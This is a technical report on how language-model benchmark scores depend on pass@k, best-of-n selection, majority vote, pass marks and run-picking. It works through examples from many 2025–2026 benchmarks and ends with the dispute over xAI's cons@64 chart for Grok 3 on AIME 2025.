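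*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks that involve adapting a published laboratory protocol to a new experiment. A judge model marks each answer against a weighted checklist, so an answer can earn partial credit. Each model attempted each task ten times, and the paper calculates the expected best score among k of those attempts. This measure would equal pass@k if every score were 0 or 1.

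| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.551 | 0.575 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.592 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.498 | 0.527 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.369 | 0.435 | 0.503 | 0.549 |

With one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are statistically indistinguishable. With ten, Kimi K3 is 5 points ahead and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. GLM 5.2 also overtakes GPT-5.6 Luna, though their intervals at k = 10 overlap.

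Sivakumar and colleagues attribute Kimi K3's rise to its more varied answers, some weaker and some more complete than GPT-5.6 Sol's. To see why variation helps, suppose one model always scores 0.5 on a task and another scores 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. Both average 0.5, but the second model's expected best score is 0.6 with two attempts and almost 0.7 with ten.

Part of the reversal comes from how the evaluators treated responses in the wrong format. They scored these as zero, which affected 4.2% of Kimi K3's attempts and 12.1% of GLM 5.2's, but none of the OpenAI models'. The zeros lower a model's average but hardly affect its best-of-ten score. If they were spread evenly over the tasks, GLM 5.2's average on its valid responses would be about 0.42, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.413. An outsider rerunning the evaluation would need to score invalid responses the same way.

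The ranking can change with the aggregation rule as well as with k. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models eight times on 160 accounting tasks, and a different model came first on each of three measures. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the marking criteria (56.4%), Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest pass@8 (21.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass^8 (2.6%). The last two results are weak evidence of a real difference, because Muse Spark 1.1 led Claude Fable 5 on pass@8 by only 1.4 points, or about two tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all eight runs on only about four tasks.

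### Testing whether two curves really cross

Two estimated pass@k curves can cross by chance even if the true curves do not. This matters in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic checker marks correct. In several studies, the trained model scored higher than the original at k = 1 but lower at large k. Some researchers take this crossing as evidence that training only makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

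Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, argues that separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two pass@k curves cross, and proposes another test. A claim that they cross involves at least two values of k at once, and the scores at neighbouring values come from the same attempts.

1. Run both models on the same items, making at least as many attempts per item as the largest k of interest.
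2. For each item and each k, calculate both models' unbiased pass@k estimates and subtract the original model's from the trained model's.
3. Average these differences over the items to get one difference curve. At each k, calculate a standard error from how much the differences vary between items.
4. Simulate chance movements of the curve. To do this, subtract the average curve from each item's differences, multiply all of an item's results by a single random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and average over the items again. Divide the simulated curve by the standard error at each k and record its largest distance from zero. Yang repeats this 4,000 times.
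5. Find the distance that 95% of the simulated curves stay within. Draw a band that many standard errors above and below the real difference curve. On a large enough set of items, the band contains the whole true curve about 95% of the time.
6. Accept the crossing only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k.

Step 4 uses one random number per item so that results at neighbouring values of k move together, as they do in the real data. The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for multiple tests, would treat every k as a separate chance of error and require far too much evidence. In one simulation of a simpler test for any loss at all, Yang's method detected a real loss 22% of the time, compared with 11% for Bonferroni.

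On 1,060 competition problems with 128 attempts each, DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained on mathematics, led its original version by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 2.0 points at k = 128. The estimated curves crossed at k = 22. The uncertainty band for the difference in scores was above zero up to k = 10 and below zero from k = 61, so the trained model first fell behind somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts.

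Yang tested nine publicly available trained models at ordinary limits on answer length, and the scores of six appeared to cross those of their original versions. Only one of these crossings met the criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models.

The limit on answer length can determine the result. An answer counts as wrong if the model reaches the limit before finishing, and the original models tended to write longer answers than the trained ones. On one set of 1,000 problems, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the original model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed visibly, but the crossing did not pass the test. At 32,000 it did. Someone who reruns the evaluation with the same k and temperature but a lower length limit may therefore reverse the comparison.

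A test that fails to confirm a crossing does not show that the curves never cross. For ProRL, another trained model, Yang estimated that 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would confirm a real crossing only 14% of the time. Adding problems helps more than adding attempts, because more attempts reduce only the random variation within each problem, while much of the uncertainty comes from differences between problems. With about a million answers in total, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts per model gave an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss at a strict significance level, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 attempts.

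These calculations treat the problems as a sample from a wider population, so the uncertainty is smaller when a rerun is meant only to check whether two models' scores cross on one fixed benchmark.

Yang traces the confirmed crossings, where the trained model falls behind at large k, to a small group of problems that the original model could solve but the trained model never did. These were 2–3% of the problems the original model could solve, and the trained model usually failed them by repeating the same wrong answer. For example, the original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none, so average pass@1 rose across the pair while the number solved at pass@128 fell from two to one.

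### When extra attempts change little

Coding agents can differ widely between their best and worst runs. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 284 software tasks, such as answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising programs. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. Across the agents tested, pass@3 was two to three times as high as pass^3.

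The published pass@1 and pass^3 for GPT-5.4 also limit what its pass@3 can be. The 14.3-point gap between them must come from tasks that it solved once or twice in three attempts. If it solved all of those tasks twice, its pass@3 would be 50.6%, and if it solved them all once, 72.1%. If its pass@3 were twice its pass^3, it would be about 58%.

This spread would be even wider if the tasks were equally difficult. A model with a 43.5% chance of solving each task would have a pass@3 of 82% and a pass^3 of 8%. GPT-5.4's two scores are closer together because it solves some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

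GPT-6 Astra shows a much more extreme version of this on desktop computer tasks. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran it five times at low reasoning effort on 50 tasks from the benchmark OSWorld. Its pass@k score rose only from 87.2% at k = 1 to 88.0% at k = 5. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. More attempts could help only on the two tasks with a single failure, and any two attempts at either task included a success, so the score did not rise after k = 2. Pass^5 was 84%, 4 points below pass@5.

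Raising k mattered more when Aggarwal and colleagues made a small change to the set-up, using faster software to pass actions and screenshots between the agent and the computer. With that software, the score rose from 86.8% at k = 1 to 90.0% at k = 5. Half of that 3.2-point rise came from one task that the agent solved in only one of its five runs.

Going from one attempt to k raises an item's expected score by (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k. With k = 5, the gain is 0.01 for an item with p = 0.99 and 0.004 for one with p = 0.001, but 0.535 for one with p = 0.33. The number of attempts therefore matters little when the model solves nearly every item either almost always or with a chance far below 1/k. Two evaluators who used different values of k on such a benchmark could get similar scores.

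However, a curve that is flat up to k = 5 may rise again at higher k. If GPT-6 Astra had a 5% chance per attempt on each of the six tasks it never solved, there would still be about a one in five chance that all 30 attempts at them failed. With the same 5% chance, its pass@100 would be close to 100%.

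## Three meanings of best-of-n

Pass@k gives credit for any success, but a person using the model usually needs one answer, and something has to choose it. The label "best-of-n" suggests that an evaluation included such a choice without saying who or what made it. Papers use the label for three procedures:

- The answer key chooses. The evaluator marks all n attempts at an item and counts the best one.
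- A selector chooses without seeing the answer key. It may rely on the model's own probabilities, a second model's opinion or tests that the system is allowed to see. The evaluator marks only the chosen attempt.
- The evaluator runs the whole evaluation n times and reports the highest total.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of 50 of them and a 0.1 chance of solving each of the other 50. Five runs average 50%, and the highest of the five totals is typically about 53.5%. Using the answer key to pick the best of the five attempts at each item gives a score of about 70.5%. If a selector picks the attempts instead, the score could be anywhere from 29.5% to 70.5%, depending on how often it picks a correct attempt when an item has both correct and incorrect ones.

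### Selection by the answer key

When evaluators use the answer key to choose the best of n attempts, an item scores 1 if at least one attempt is correct, so best-of-n is the same as pass@n. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples picked by an "oracle" that already knows the unit tests. Many later papers call the result an oracle score. An outsider can rerun it using the usual pass@k estimator.

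Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) labels such a score clearly. Its scores are pass@1 unless marked otherwise, and it reports pass@8 for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory. For the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, it reports the average of eight runs.

### Selection without the answer key

Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of selection with Codex-S on the 164 problems in HumanEval. With one attempt per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, selecting with the benchmark's unit tests gave a score of 77.5%, and selecting by the model's own probabilities gave 44.5%. So for about 54 problems, Codex-S wrote at least one correct program, but selecting by probability returned a wrong one.

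That selector chose the program with the highest mean log-probability, which is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token. Choosing by the sum instead can do slightly worse than choosing at random. Every extra token makes the sum more negative, so the sum favours short programs. For example, ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a sum of −1.05, while 50 tokens with probability 0.95 each have a sum of −2.56, even though the model was more confident of each token in the longer program. An outsider therefore needs to know whether "chosen by log-probability" refers to the sum or the mean.

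In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measures a selector by its "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves. Choosing Codex-S samples by mean log-probability recovered (44.5 − 37.7) / (77.5 − 37.7), or about 17%. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a 0–100 scale, and choosing the highest-rated response recovered 21%.

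GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the responses were good or all were poor, and recognising those prompts does not help to choose between responses. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of responses, asking it which of the two was better raised recovery from 21% to 61%. The same judge can therefore produce very different best-of-n scores, depending on how the evaluator prompts it and breaks ties. Most of Landesberg's responses came from different models or instructions, so recovery may differ for repeated attempts by one model.

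Changing the selector can affect a best-of-n score as much as changing the model. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. With eight attempts, it scored 59.4% and 59.6% with two existing selectors and 68.2% with the paper's own. The score depends on both the agent and the selector, so someone with only the agent cannot rerun the evaluation.

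The selector may be a stronger model than the one under test. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help choose among 16 attempts by two open Qwen models. Random choice would have solved 22.6% of tasks for one model and 39.6% for the other, while perfect choice would have solved 51.4% and 65.6%. A score's position between those limits depends on Claude's judgement, although a table might list the score as Qwen's.

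*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also mixed candidates from different models, taking one attempt per task from each of three models and having a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose among them. The individual attempts averaged 76.1%, and the four-model system scored 78.2%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 84.4%.

### When extra attempts hurt

Pass@k cannot fall as k grows, but a selected score can, because an extra attempt may be a wrong answer that the selector ranks above a correct one. In the earlier example with four attempts, A, B, C and D, only B is correct. If a selector ranks A first, then B, C and D, it chooses B only when B is among the candidates and A is not.

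| Attempts to choose from (k) | Selector's score | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that follow written rules, gives the exact calculation for 16 stored responses per prompt. In general, if the selector has ranked n stored attempts from best to worst, the attempt in position r is the highest-ranked in a random group of k with probability

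C(n − r, k − 1) / C(n, k).

Adding up these probabilities for the correct attempts gives the expected score for every k from a single set of results. In the example, B is in position 2, so for k = 2 its probability is C(2, 1) / C(4, 2) = 2/6. The method needs a selector that scores each attempt separately, because one that compares attempts with each other may rank them differently depending on which others are in the group.

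The gap between a real selector's score and pass@k also grows with the number of attempts. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), which used openly available selectors for coding agents, the gap reached 15 points at k = 16 and kept widening. In *SWE-World*, scores from one of the older selectors fluctuated noticeably with three or more attempts.

A selector can also beat the candidates by answering the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about videos and found that a model asked to choose among existing answers sometimes gave an option that none of the attempts had chosen. If that option was correct, ordinary marking counted it as a successful selection. One selector did this on fewer than 9% of questions in every dataset, but this still inflated its accuracy. Evaluators therefore have to report whether answers from outside the candidate set receive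 credit.

### A developer's score with a private selector

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The main score, 77.2%, was an average over ten trials. The announcement describes the agent's two tools, gives the 200,000-token limit on its reasoning and quotes an addition to the prompt, so an outsider could attempt a close rerun.

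The other score, 82.0%, was for a "high compute" version. According to the announcement, Anthropic sampled multiple attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the visible regression tests (which check that a program's existing features still work), and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. Anthropic says this procedure used no information from the hidden tests that mark the answers, which makes 82.0% a more meaningful estimate of what a user could obtain than if those tests had been used to choose the answer.

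The announcement omits the number of attempts, the identity of the scoring model, what happens if every attempt breaks a test, and whether 82.0% is an average over repeats of the whole procedure. An outsider can reproduce the filter, since the regression tests are visible, but would have to use a different scoring model and guess the number of attempts. The resulting score would be for a different system, so if it came out at 79%, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's score was too high or the outsider's scoring model was worse.

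The outsider could instead make eight attempts per task and check that 82.0% lies between pass@1 and pass@8. This check is weak because most selected scores would fall in that range.

### The highest of several whole runs

Reporting the best of several identical runs raises a score by luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the Chatbot Arena rankings, proves that this happens whenever scores vary. If a single run scores at most x with probability F(x), then n independent runs all score at most x with probability F(x)^n, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The highest score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed x, so its average is higher.

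If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. The table converts these figures into percentage points for a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points, the figure for the 100-item benchmark at the start of this section. The last column doesn't depend on the bell-curve assumption. If a developer publishes the best of five runs and an outsider makes one more under the same conditions, each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest, apart from ties.

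| Runs by the developer | Expected excess of the best run over the mean | Chance that one rerun beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 1 in 11 |

An honest rerun should therefore score lower, and a result 3 or 4 points below a best-of-five score does not mean that either side made a mistake. The developer can prevent the problem by publishing the mean of the same five runs.

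Reporting the best of several runs raises a score more when the evaluation is noisier. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran up to 14 models three times on 300 agent tasks and published the standard deviation of each model's average score. On general office and service tasks, the median standard deviation was 1.2 points, so taking the best of three runs would add about one point. On tasks with images and video, Qwen 3.5 averaged 50.2% with a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Its best run of three would be expected to score about 54.4%, the same as GPT-5.4's average. A table that compared one model's best run with another's average could therefore show a tie between models whose averages are 4 points apart.

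The inflation also grows if the evaluator takes the maximum over smaller parts of the benchmark. For example, the 100-item benchmark could be divided into ten subtasks, each with five easy and five hard items. Choosing the best of five runs separately for each subtask would give an expected total of about 60.5%, compared with 53.5% for the best whole run and 70.5% for the best attempt at each item. *OptiCom* (2026) reports both the mean and the maximum of five runs and states that the maximum does not combine the best runs from different subtasks. *1GC-7RC* (2026), which tests agents on seven machine-learning research tasks, does combine each agent's best result on each task, but puts this summary in an appendix because the mean is a better guide to expected performance.

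Some papers leave readers to work out what the maximum covers. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which had agents reproduce results from astrophysics papers, reports an average of 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "Best-of-N" score of 0.39. It does not state N. The text mentions three attempts per paper, but the table captions mention an average of six. The table also gives a standard deviation of 0.03. If that is the variation between runs, the best of six whole runs should score about 0.26. If it is the uncertainty of a six-run average, the best should score about 0.31. Both are well below 0.39, so the column probably takes the best attempt at each paper or task. A reader who took it to mean the best whole run would wrongly conclude that the published score was far too high.

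Extra runs can also show whether a published single run was lucky. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) repeated one configuration, Astra Max, five times on each of 29 tasks. The official run scored slightly below the average of the repeats and beat all five on only one task. It would have come first on about five tasks by chance, so luck had not inflated the official score.

### Choosing the best prompt or setting

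An evaluator may also try five prompts and report only the highest score. As with tuned temperatures, part of the gain may be luck, but part may come from using a better prompt, and a rerun with the same prompt would keep that second part.

Suppose the true scores of prompts have a standard deviation of 4 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to each run. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, since 4² + 3² = 5². The highest-scoring of five prompts will score about 5.8 points above the average prompt. On average, about 3.7 of those points come from a better prompt and 2.1 from luck. An outsider should expect to score about 2 points below the published result with the same prompt, or nearly 6 points below it with an ordinary one.

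The better prompt may also suit these particular questions and help less with new ones. Evaluators can avoid both problems by choosing the prompt on separate questions and then running it once on the questions they report. If they compare settings on the reported questions, they should publish all the results. Anthropic's announcement does this for one setting. It reports 78.2% for a version with a longer context but keeps 77.2% as the main score because the longer-context version had been involved in recent technical problems.

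### Best-of-k with partial credit

Many agent benchmarks score each attempt on a scale from 0 to 1, so "at least one success" has no direct meaning. One solution is to report the expected highest score among k attempts. *A-MapReduce* (2026) calls the highest score in N runs "Max@N" and reserves "Pass@N" for results that are either right or wrong.

Sivakumar and colleagues used this measure for laboratory protocols and estimated it by repeatedly drawing k attempts at random. The formula for ranked attempts gives the exact average if the attempts are ranked by mark. For example, if four attempts earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the first three have probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of being the highest in a random pair. The expected best of two is therefore 0.45 + 0.233 + 0.1 = 0.783, while the average mark is 0.6.

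The strongest model in their test, Claude Opus 5, rose from 0.592 with one attempt to 0.753 with ten. Part of such a rise can come from errors in marking. If ten answers were equally good and the marker's errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest mark would still be about 0.08 above the average, because choosing the highest mark favours answers that were marked too generously.

Another solution is to set a pass mark. In *Claw-Eval*, an attempt passes at 0.75, and a task counts towards Pass@3 if the best of three attempts passes. A pass mark can greatly widen the gap between models. On 38 tasks that required a conversation with a simulated user, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 64.0% and Nemotron 3 Super 56.2%, but their Pass@3 scores were 60.5% and 13.2%. Many of Nemotron's attempts must have earned substantial credit without reaching the pass mark.

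Ye, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the pass mark by recalculating the results with values from 0.60 to 0.90. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, to compare each Pass^3 ranking of models with the ranking at 0.75. The correlation was at least 0.89 for pass marks from 0.70 to 0.80, and fell to 0.80 at 0.60 and 0.74 at 0.90. Among 14 models without ties, 0.89 means that about 5 of the 91 pairs swap order, and 0.74 means about 12, so the ranking is fairly robust to small changes in the pass mark. The published test does not cover the Pass@3 ranking or show how much the scores change. A higher pass mark can only lower scores, so an outsider who reran the evaluation with 0.80 might confirm the order of the models and still get lower scores for all of them.

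Results also depend on how *Claw-Eval* calculates each attempt's mark. An attempt that breaks no safety rule earns 0.8 times its completion score plus 0.2 times a score for recovering from simulated faults. The main results include no simulated faults, so the recovery score is automatically 1, and an agent can reach the pass mark of 0.75 by completing about 69% of a task. An outsider who left out the recovery score but kept the same pass mark would make the test harder. The paper's text requires a mark above 0.75, but its formula also accepts exactly 0.75.

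### When best-of-n is the right score

Selecting attempts with the answer key is useful for estimating an upper limit. If pass@16 is 51%, no selector that only chooses among those 16 attempts can score higher, and the difference between 51% and a selector's actual score is the most that a better selector could gain. Sivakumar and colleagues report best-of-k for this reason, because a scientist can compare several suggestions before acting on one. Reaching the limit requires the scientist to always recognise the best suggestion, and the limit does not apply to a system that combines attempts or writes a new answer after reading them. Anyone reporting the score this way should state that they selected attempts with the answer key, and whether they did so per item, per subtask or per run.

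A selected score is appropriate when the product also selects one output from several. Chen and colleagues give the example of a code-completion tool that has no unit tests and should show the programmer only one suggestion. If the tool generates several and displays the one with the highest mean log-probability, a single-attempt score would understate how often the displayed suggestion is correct, and pass@k would overstate it.

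In that case the selector is part of the system under test, and the report has to describe it as carefully as the model: its version and instructions, what information it receives, how many attempts it chooses from, how it breaks ties, and what it does if it rejects every attempt. Publishing pass@1 and pass@n for the same attempts lets readers separate the model's contribution from the selector's. A developer that keeps its selector private can still release the attempts and the selector's scores. Outsiders could then check the choices and the grading, though they could not run the selector on new attempts.

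## Majority vote and the dispute over Grok 3's scores

Majority vote also chooses one answer from several attempts, but it needs no selector model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for language models that reason step by step. The method samples many solutions to each question, ignores the reasoning, and keeps the most common final answer. Maj@k, also written cons@k for "consensus", is the chance that the most common answer among k attempts is correct, averaged over items. The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but not necessarily more than half.

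On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 attempts. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that correct solutions may take different routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. If a model keeps making the same mistake, the vote favours that wrong answer.

### When voting raises or lowers a score

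Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently correct with probability p. A majority vote over three attempts is correct if at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| Chance per attempt (p) | Vote, k = 3 | Vote, k = 5 | pass@3 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.936 | 0.990 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.784 | 0.922 |

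With more attempts, the majority-vote score moves towards 1 if p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is above 0.5, and towards 0 if p is below 0.5. Pass@k rises in both cases.

With more than two possible answers, the success rate alone doesn't determine the result of a majority vote. Codex solves one HumanEval problem with probability 0.17. If that problem were a question with a short numerical answer, the vote would also depend on how the wrong answers were distributed. If the most common wrong answer had probability 0.10 and the others were all rare, the correct answer would be the most likely one, and a vote over 64 attempts would be correct about 86% of the time. If the most common wrong answer had probability 0.30, the vote would be correct only about 6% of the time. In both cases, pass@1 is 0.17 and pass@64 is above 0.999.

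Real benchmarks contain both kinds of item, so voting can lower a score. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, gives results under both rules for GPQA-Diamond. On the 19 biology questions, o1 averaged 69.2% with single attempts and scored 68.4%, or 13 questions, with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The earlier o1-preview averaged 65.9% with single attempts and scored 73.7%, or 14 questions, with the vote. It therefore trailed o1 on single attempts but led by just one question on the vote.

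The same table's apparent reversal on the whole benchmark, with vote scores of 78.3% for o1-preview and 78.0% for o1, is probably a mistake in the table. The vote results for biology, chemistry (93 questions) and physics (86 questions) add up to 147 correct answers out of 198 (74.2%) for o1-preview and 155 (78.3%) for o1. On those totals, o1 leads by 4 points, the same as on single attempts.

### Why the number of correct attempts is not enough

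An evaluator who knows only n and c for each item can calculate pass@k but usually cannot work out the result of a majority vote. Suppose four of ten attempts are correct. The correct answer wins by four votes to one if the six wrong attempts all give different answers, but loses by six to four if they all give the same one. Unless no attempt is correct or more than half are, the evaluator needs the answers themselves to determine the result.

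Some software calculates a "consensus" score from the number of correct attempts anyway. AISBench's *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, the documentation for an evaluation tool, defines cons@k as the share of items on which more than half of the k attempts are correct. This resembles the "mode" reducer in Inspect and is stricter than a vote for the most frequent answer. On the imagined question, where each attempt has a 0.17 chance of giving the correct answer and a 0.10 chance of giving the rival answer, the most frequent answer across 64 attempts is correct about 86% of the time, but the chance that more than half of the attempts are correct is practically zero.

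The difference matters for reruns because AISBench also publishes a guide to reproducing developers' scores. In it, AISBench tells users to match the published metric first, and uses a DeepSeek table with a cons@64 column as the example. If DeepSeek scored that column by the most frequent answer, a user who selects cons@64 in AISBench will tend to get a lower score, even from identical attempts.

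### Details that change the winner

Ties matter most when k is small. With two possible answers, a 60% chance of being correct on each attempt and four attempts, the vote is tied 35% of the time. The expected score is 0.475 if ties count as wrong, 0.648 if the software breaks them at random, and 0.821 if it gives credit whenever the correct answer is at least tied for first. The last rule uses the answer key to break ties, so it is partly a form of pass@k.

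The software also has to recognise different forms of the same answer. Suppose the correct answer is 1/2, and seven attempts give "1/2" twice, "0.5" twice and "2/3" three times. If the software compares the text, 2/3 wins with three votes, but if it compares values, 1/2 wins with four. It must also combine equivalent wrong answers, such as "2/3" and "4/6". A program that only checks each answer against the key would group the correct answers but count equivalent wrong answers separately, which inflates the score.

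For arithmetic problems, Wang, Wei and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is" as the model's answer. *MathArena* (2025), an independent test of models on new mathematics competitions, converts each answer into a mathematical expression before checking it. A second model also checks the answer, and people inspect any disagreement. *MathArena* averages scores across attempts rather than voting, but a vote would need at least as much care because misreading one answer can change which answer wins.

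A majority-vote score also depends on how the software treats blank answers. Suppose 30 of 64 attempts reach the token limit without an answer, 20 give the correct answer and 14 give the same wrong answer. If the software counts a blank as an answer, blank wins the vote and the item scores 0. If it discards blanks, the correct answer wins. *MathArena* checks for suspiciously short outputs and may rerun a model through another provider if the first one appears to have cut its answers short.

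Finally, some voting schemes weight each attempt. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried weighting attempts by the probability that PaLM gave to the whole solution, which favours short solutions, and the GSM8K score fell from 74.4% to 59.9%. Adjusting the probabilities for length gave 74.1%, because the adjusted probabilities hardly differed between solutions. When they averaged the adjusted weights for each answer instead of adding them, common answers lost their advantage and the score fell to 22.1%.

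### One vote is a single draw

A vote over 64 attempts produces only one right-or-wrong result per item, so it can vary more between reruns than the average of those attempts. For the question with a 0.17 success rate and a rival answer at 0.10, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05. The vote's result has a standard deviation of 0.35, because it is 1 about 86% of the time and 0 otherwise.

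Noise in majority-vote scores comes mostly from problems where the leading answers are nearly tied. If the vote is equally likely to be right or wrong on five problems in a 30-problem competition, and its result is certain on the rest, the benchmark score has a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, even with 64 attempts at every problem.

Evaluators can reduce the noise by repeating the vote and averaging the results. Wang, Wei and colleagues averaged ten runs, each with 40 new attempts per question, and the standard deviation between runs was at most half a point on every task. Ten runs of a 64-attempt vote on 30 problems would take 19,200 attempts.

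A method that takes less compute is to collect a pool of more than k answers per item, draw k of them at random without replacement, score their majority vote, and repeat many times. The average score is an unbiased estimate of maj@k for the same reason that subset counting works for pass@k.

The five answers from the start of the report were 12, 15, 12, 12 and 15, where 15 is correct. They form ten possible groups of three. The correct answer wins only in the three groups that contain both 15s, so the estimate of maj@3 is 0.3. Pass@3 is 0.9. Drawing with replacement would give a maj@3 estimate of 0.352 and introduce a bias like that of the plug-in formula.

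Resampling cannot correct for an unrepresentative pool, because the subsets overlap. A pool of 70 answers contains a huge number of 64-answer subsets, but they are nearly identical. The pool should therefore be several times larger than k. AISBench sets n equal to k, so each of its consensus scores comes from only one group of attempts per item.

### Programs, proofs and other open-ended answers

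Voting works only if several attempts give the same answer, but two correct programs or proofs rarely have the same text. Wang, Wei and colleagues limit their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, though they suggest extending it to open-ended text if there is a way to define when two responses agree. An evaluator could group programs that produce the same outputs, but the evaluator's choice of test inputs would then become part of the scoring rule.

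Evaluators use selectors for these tasks. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's system generated many programs per problem and used tests and a learned scoring function to choose 50 to submit. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that, for proofs at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the MathArena team had each model compare 32 of its own attempts in a knockout tournament.

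### xAI's chart and OpenAI's objection

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is well suited to majority vote because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In February 2025 it was at the centre of a public dispute about the method.

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 that month with a live stream. According to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*, the company said the model beat its competitors in mathematics, science and coding. xAI's written announcement of 19 February, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported that Grok 3 (Think), the version that reasons at length before answering, scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems released a week earlier. It said the score used "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". A reader who did not know the abbreviation could easily think the model had spent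 longer on one attempt.

The same paragraph lists Grok 3's scores as 84.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but doesn't name the scoring rule for either. A plain majority vote would not work for the programming score.

xAI's chart for AIME 2025 placed two Grok 3 models above o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the numbers. With votes over 64 attempts, Grok 3 scored 93.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini 90.8%. With single attempts, they scored 77.3% and 82%. The score for o3-mini-high was about 86.6%, a single-attempt average that *MathArena* had published. xAI showed no 64-attempt vote for o3-mini-high, so the chart's apparent ranking compared a vote with an average of single attempts.

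OpenAI employees objected the next day. Punto Informatico's *Grok 3, xAI ha mentito sui risultati dei benchmark* reproduces a post in which Boris Power accused the Grok team of cheating and said that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. PhoneWorld's *AI Benchmark Controversy* reports that others pointed to the missing cons@64 score. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used." LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* adds that he posted a chart for AIME 2024 with the reply.

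Babuschkin was right about the style of the chart. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI had drawn solid bars for single attempts and shaded extensions for majority votes over 64 attempts. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, an essay published before the dispute, says readers commonly missed what the shading meant. OpenAI (2025) used shading again when it announced o3-mini.

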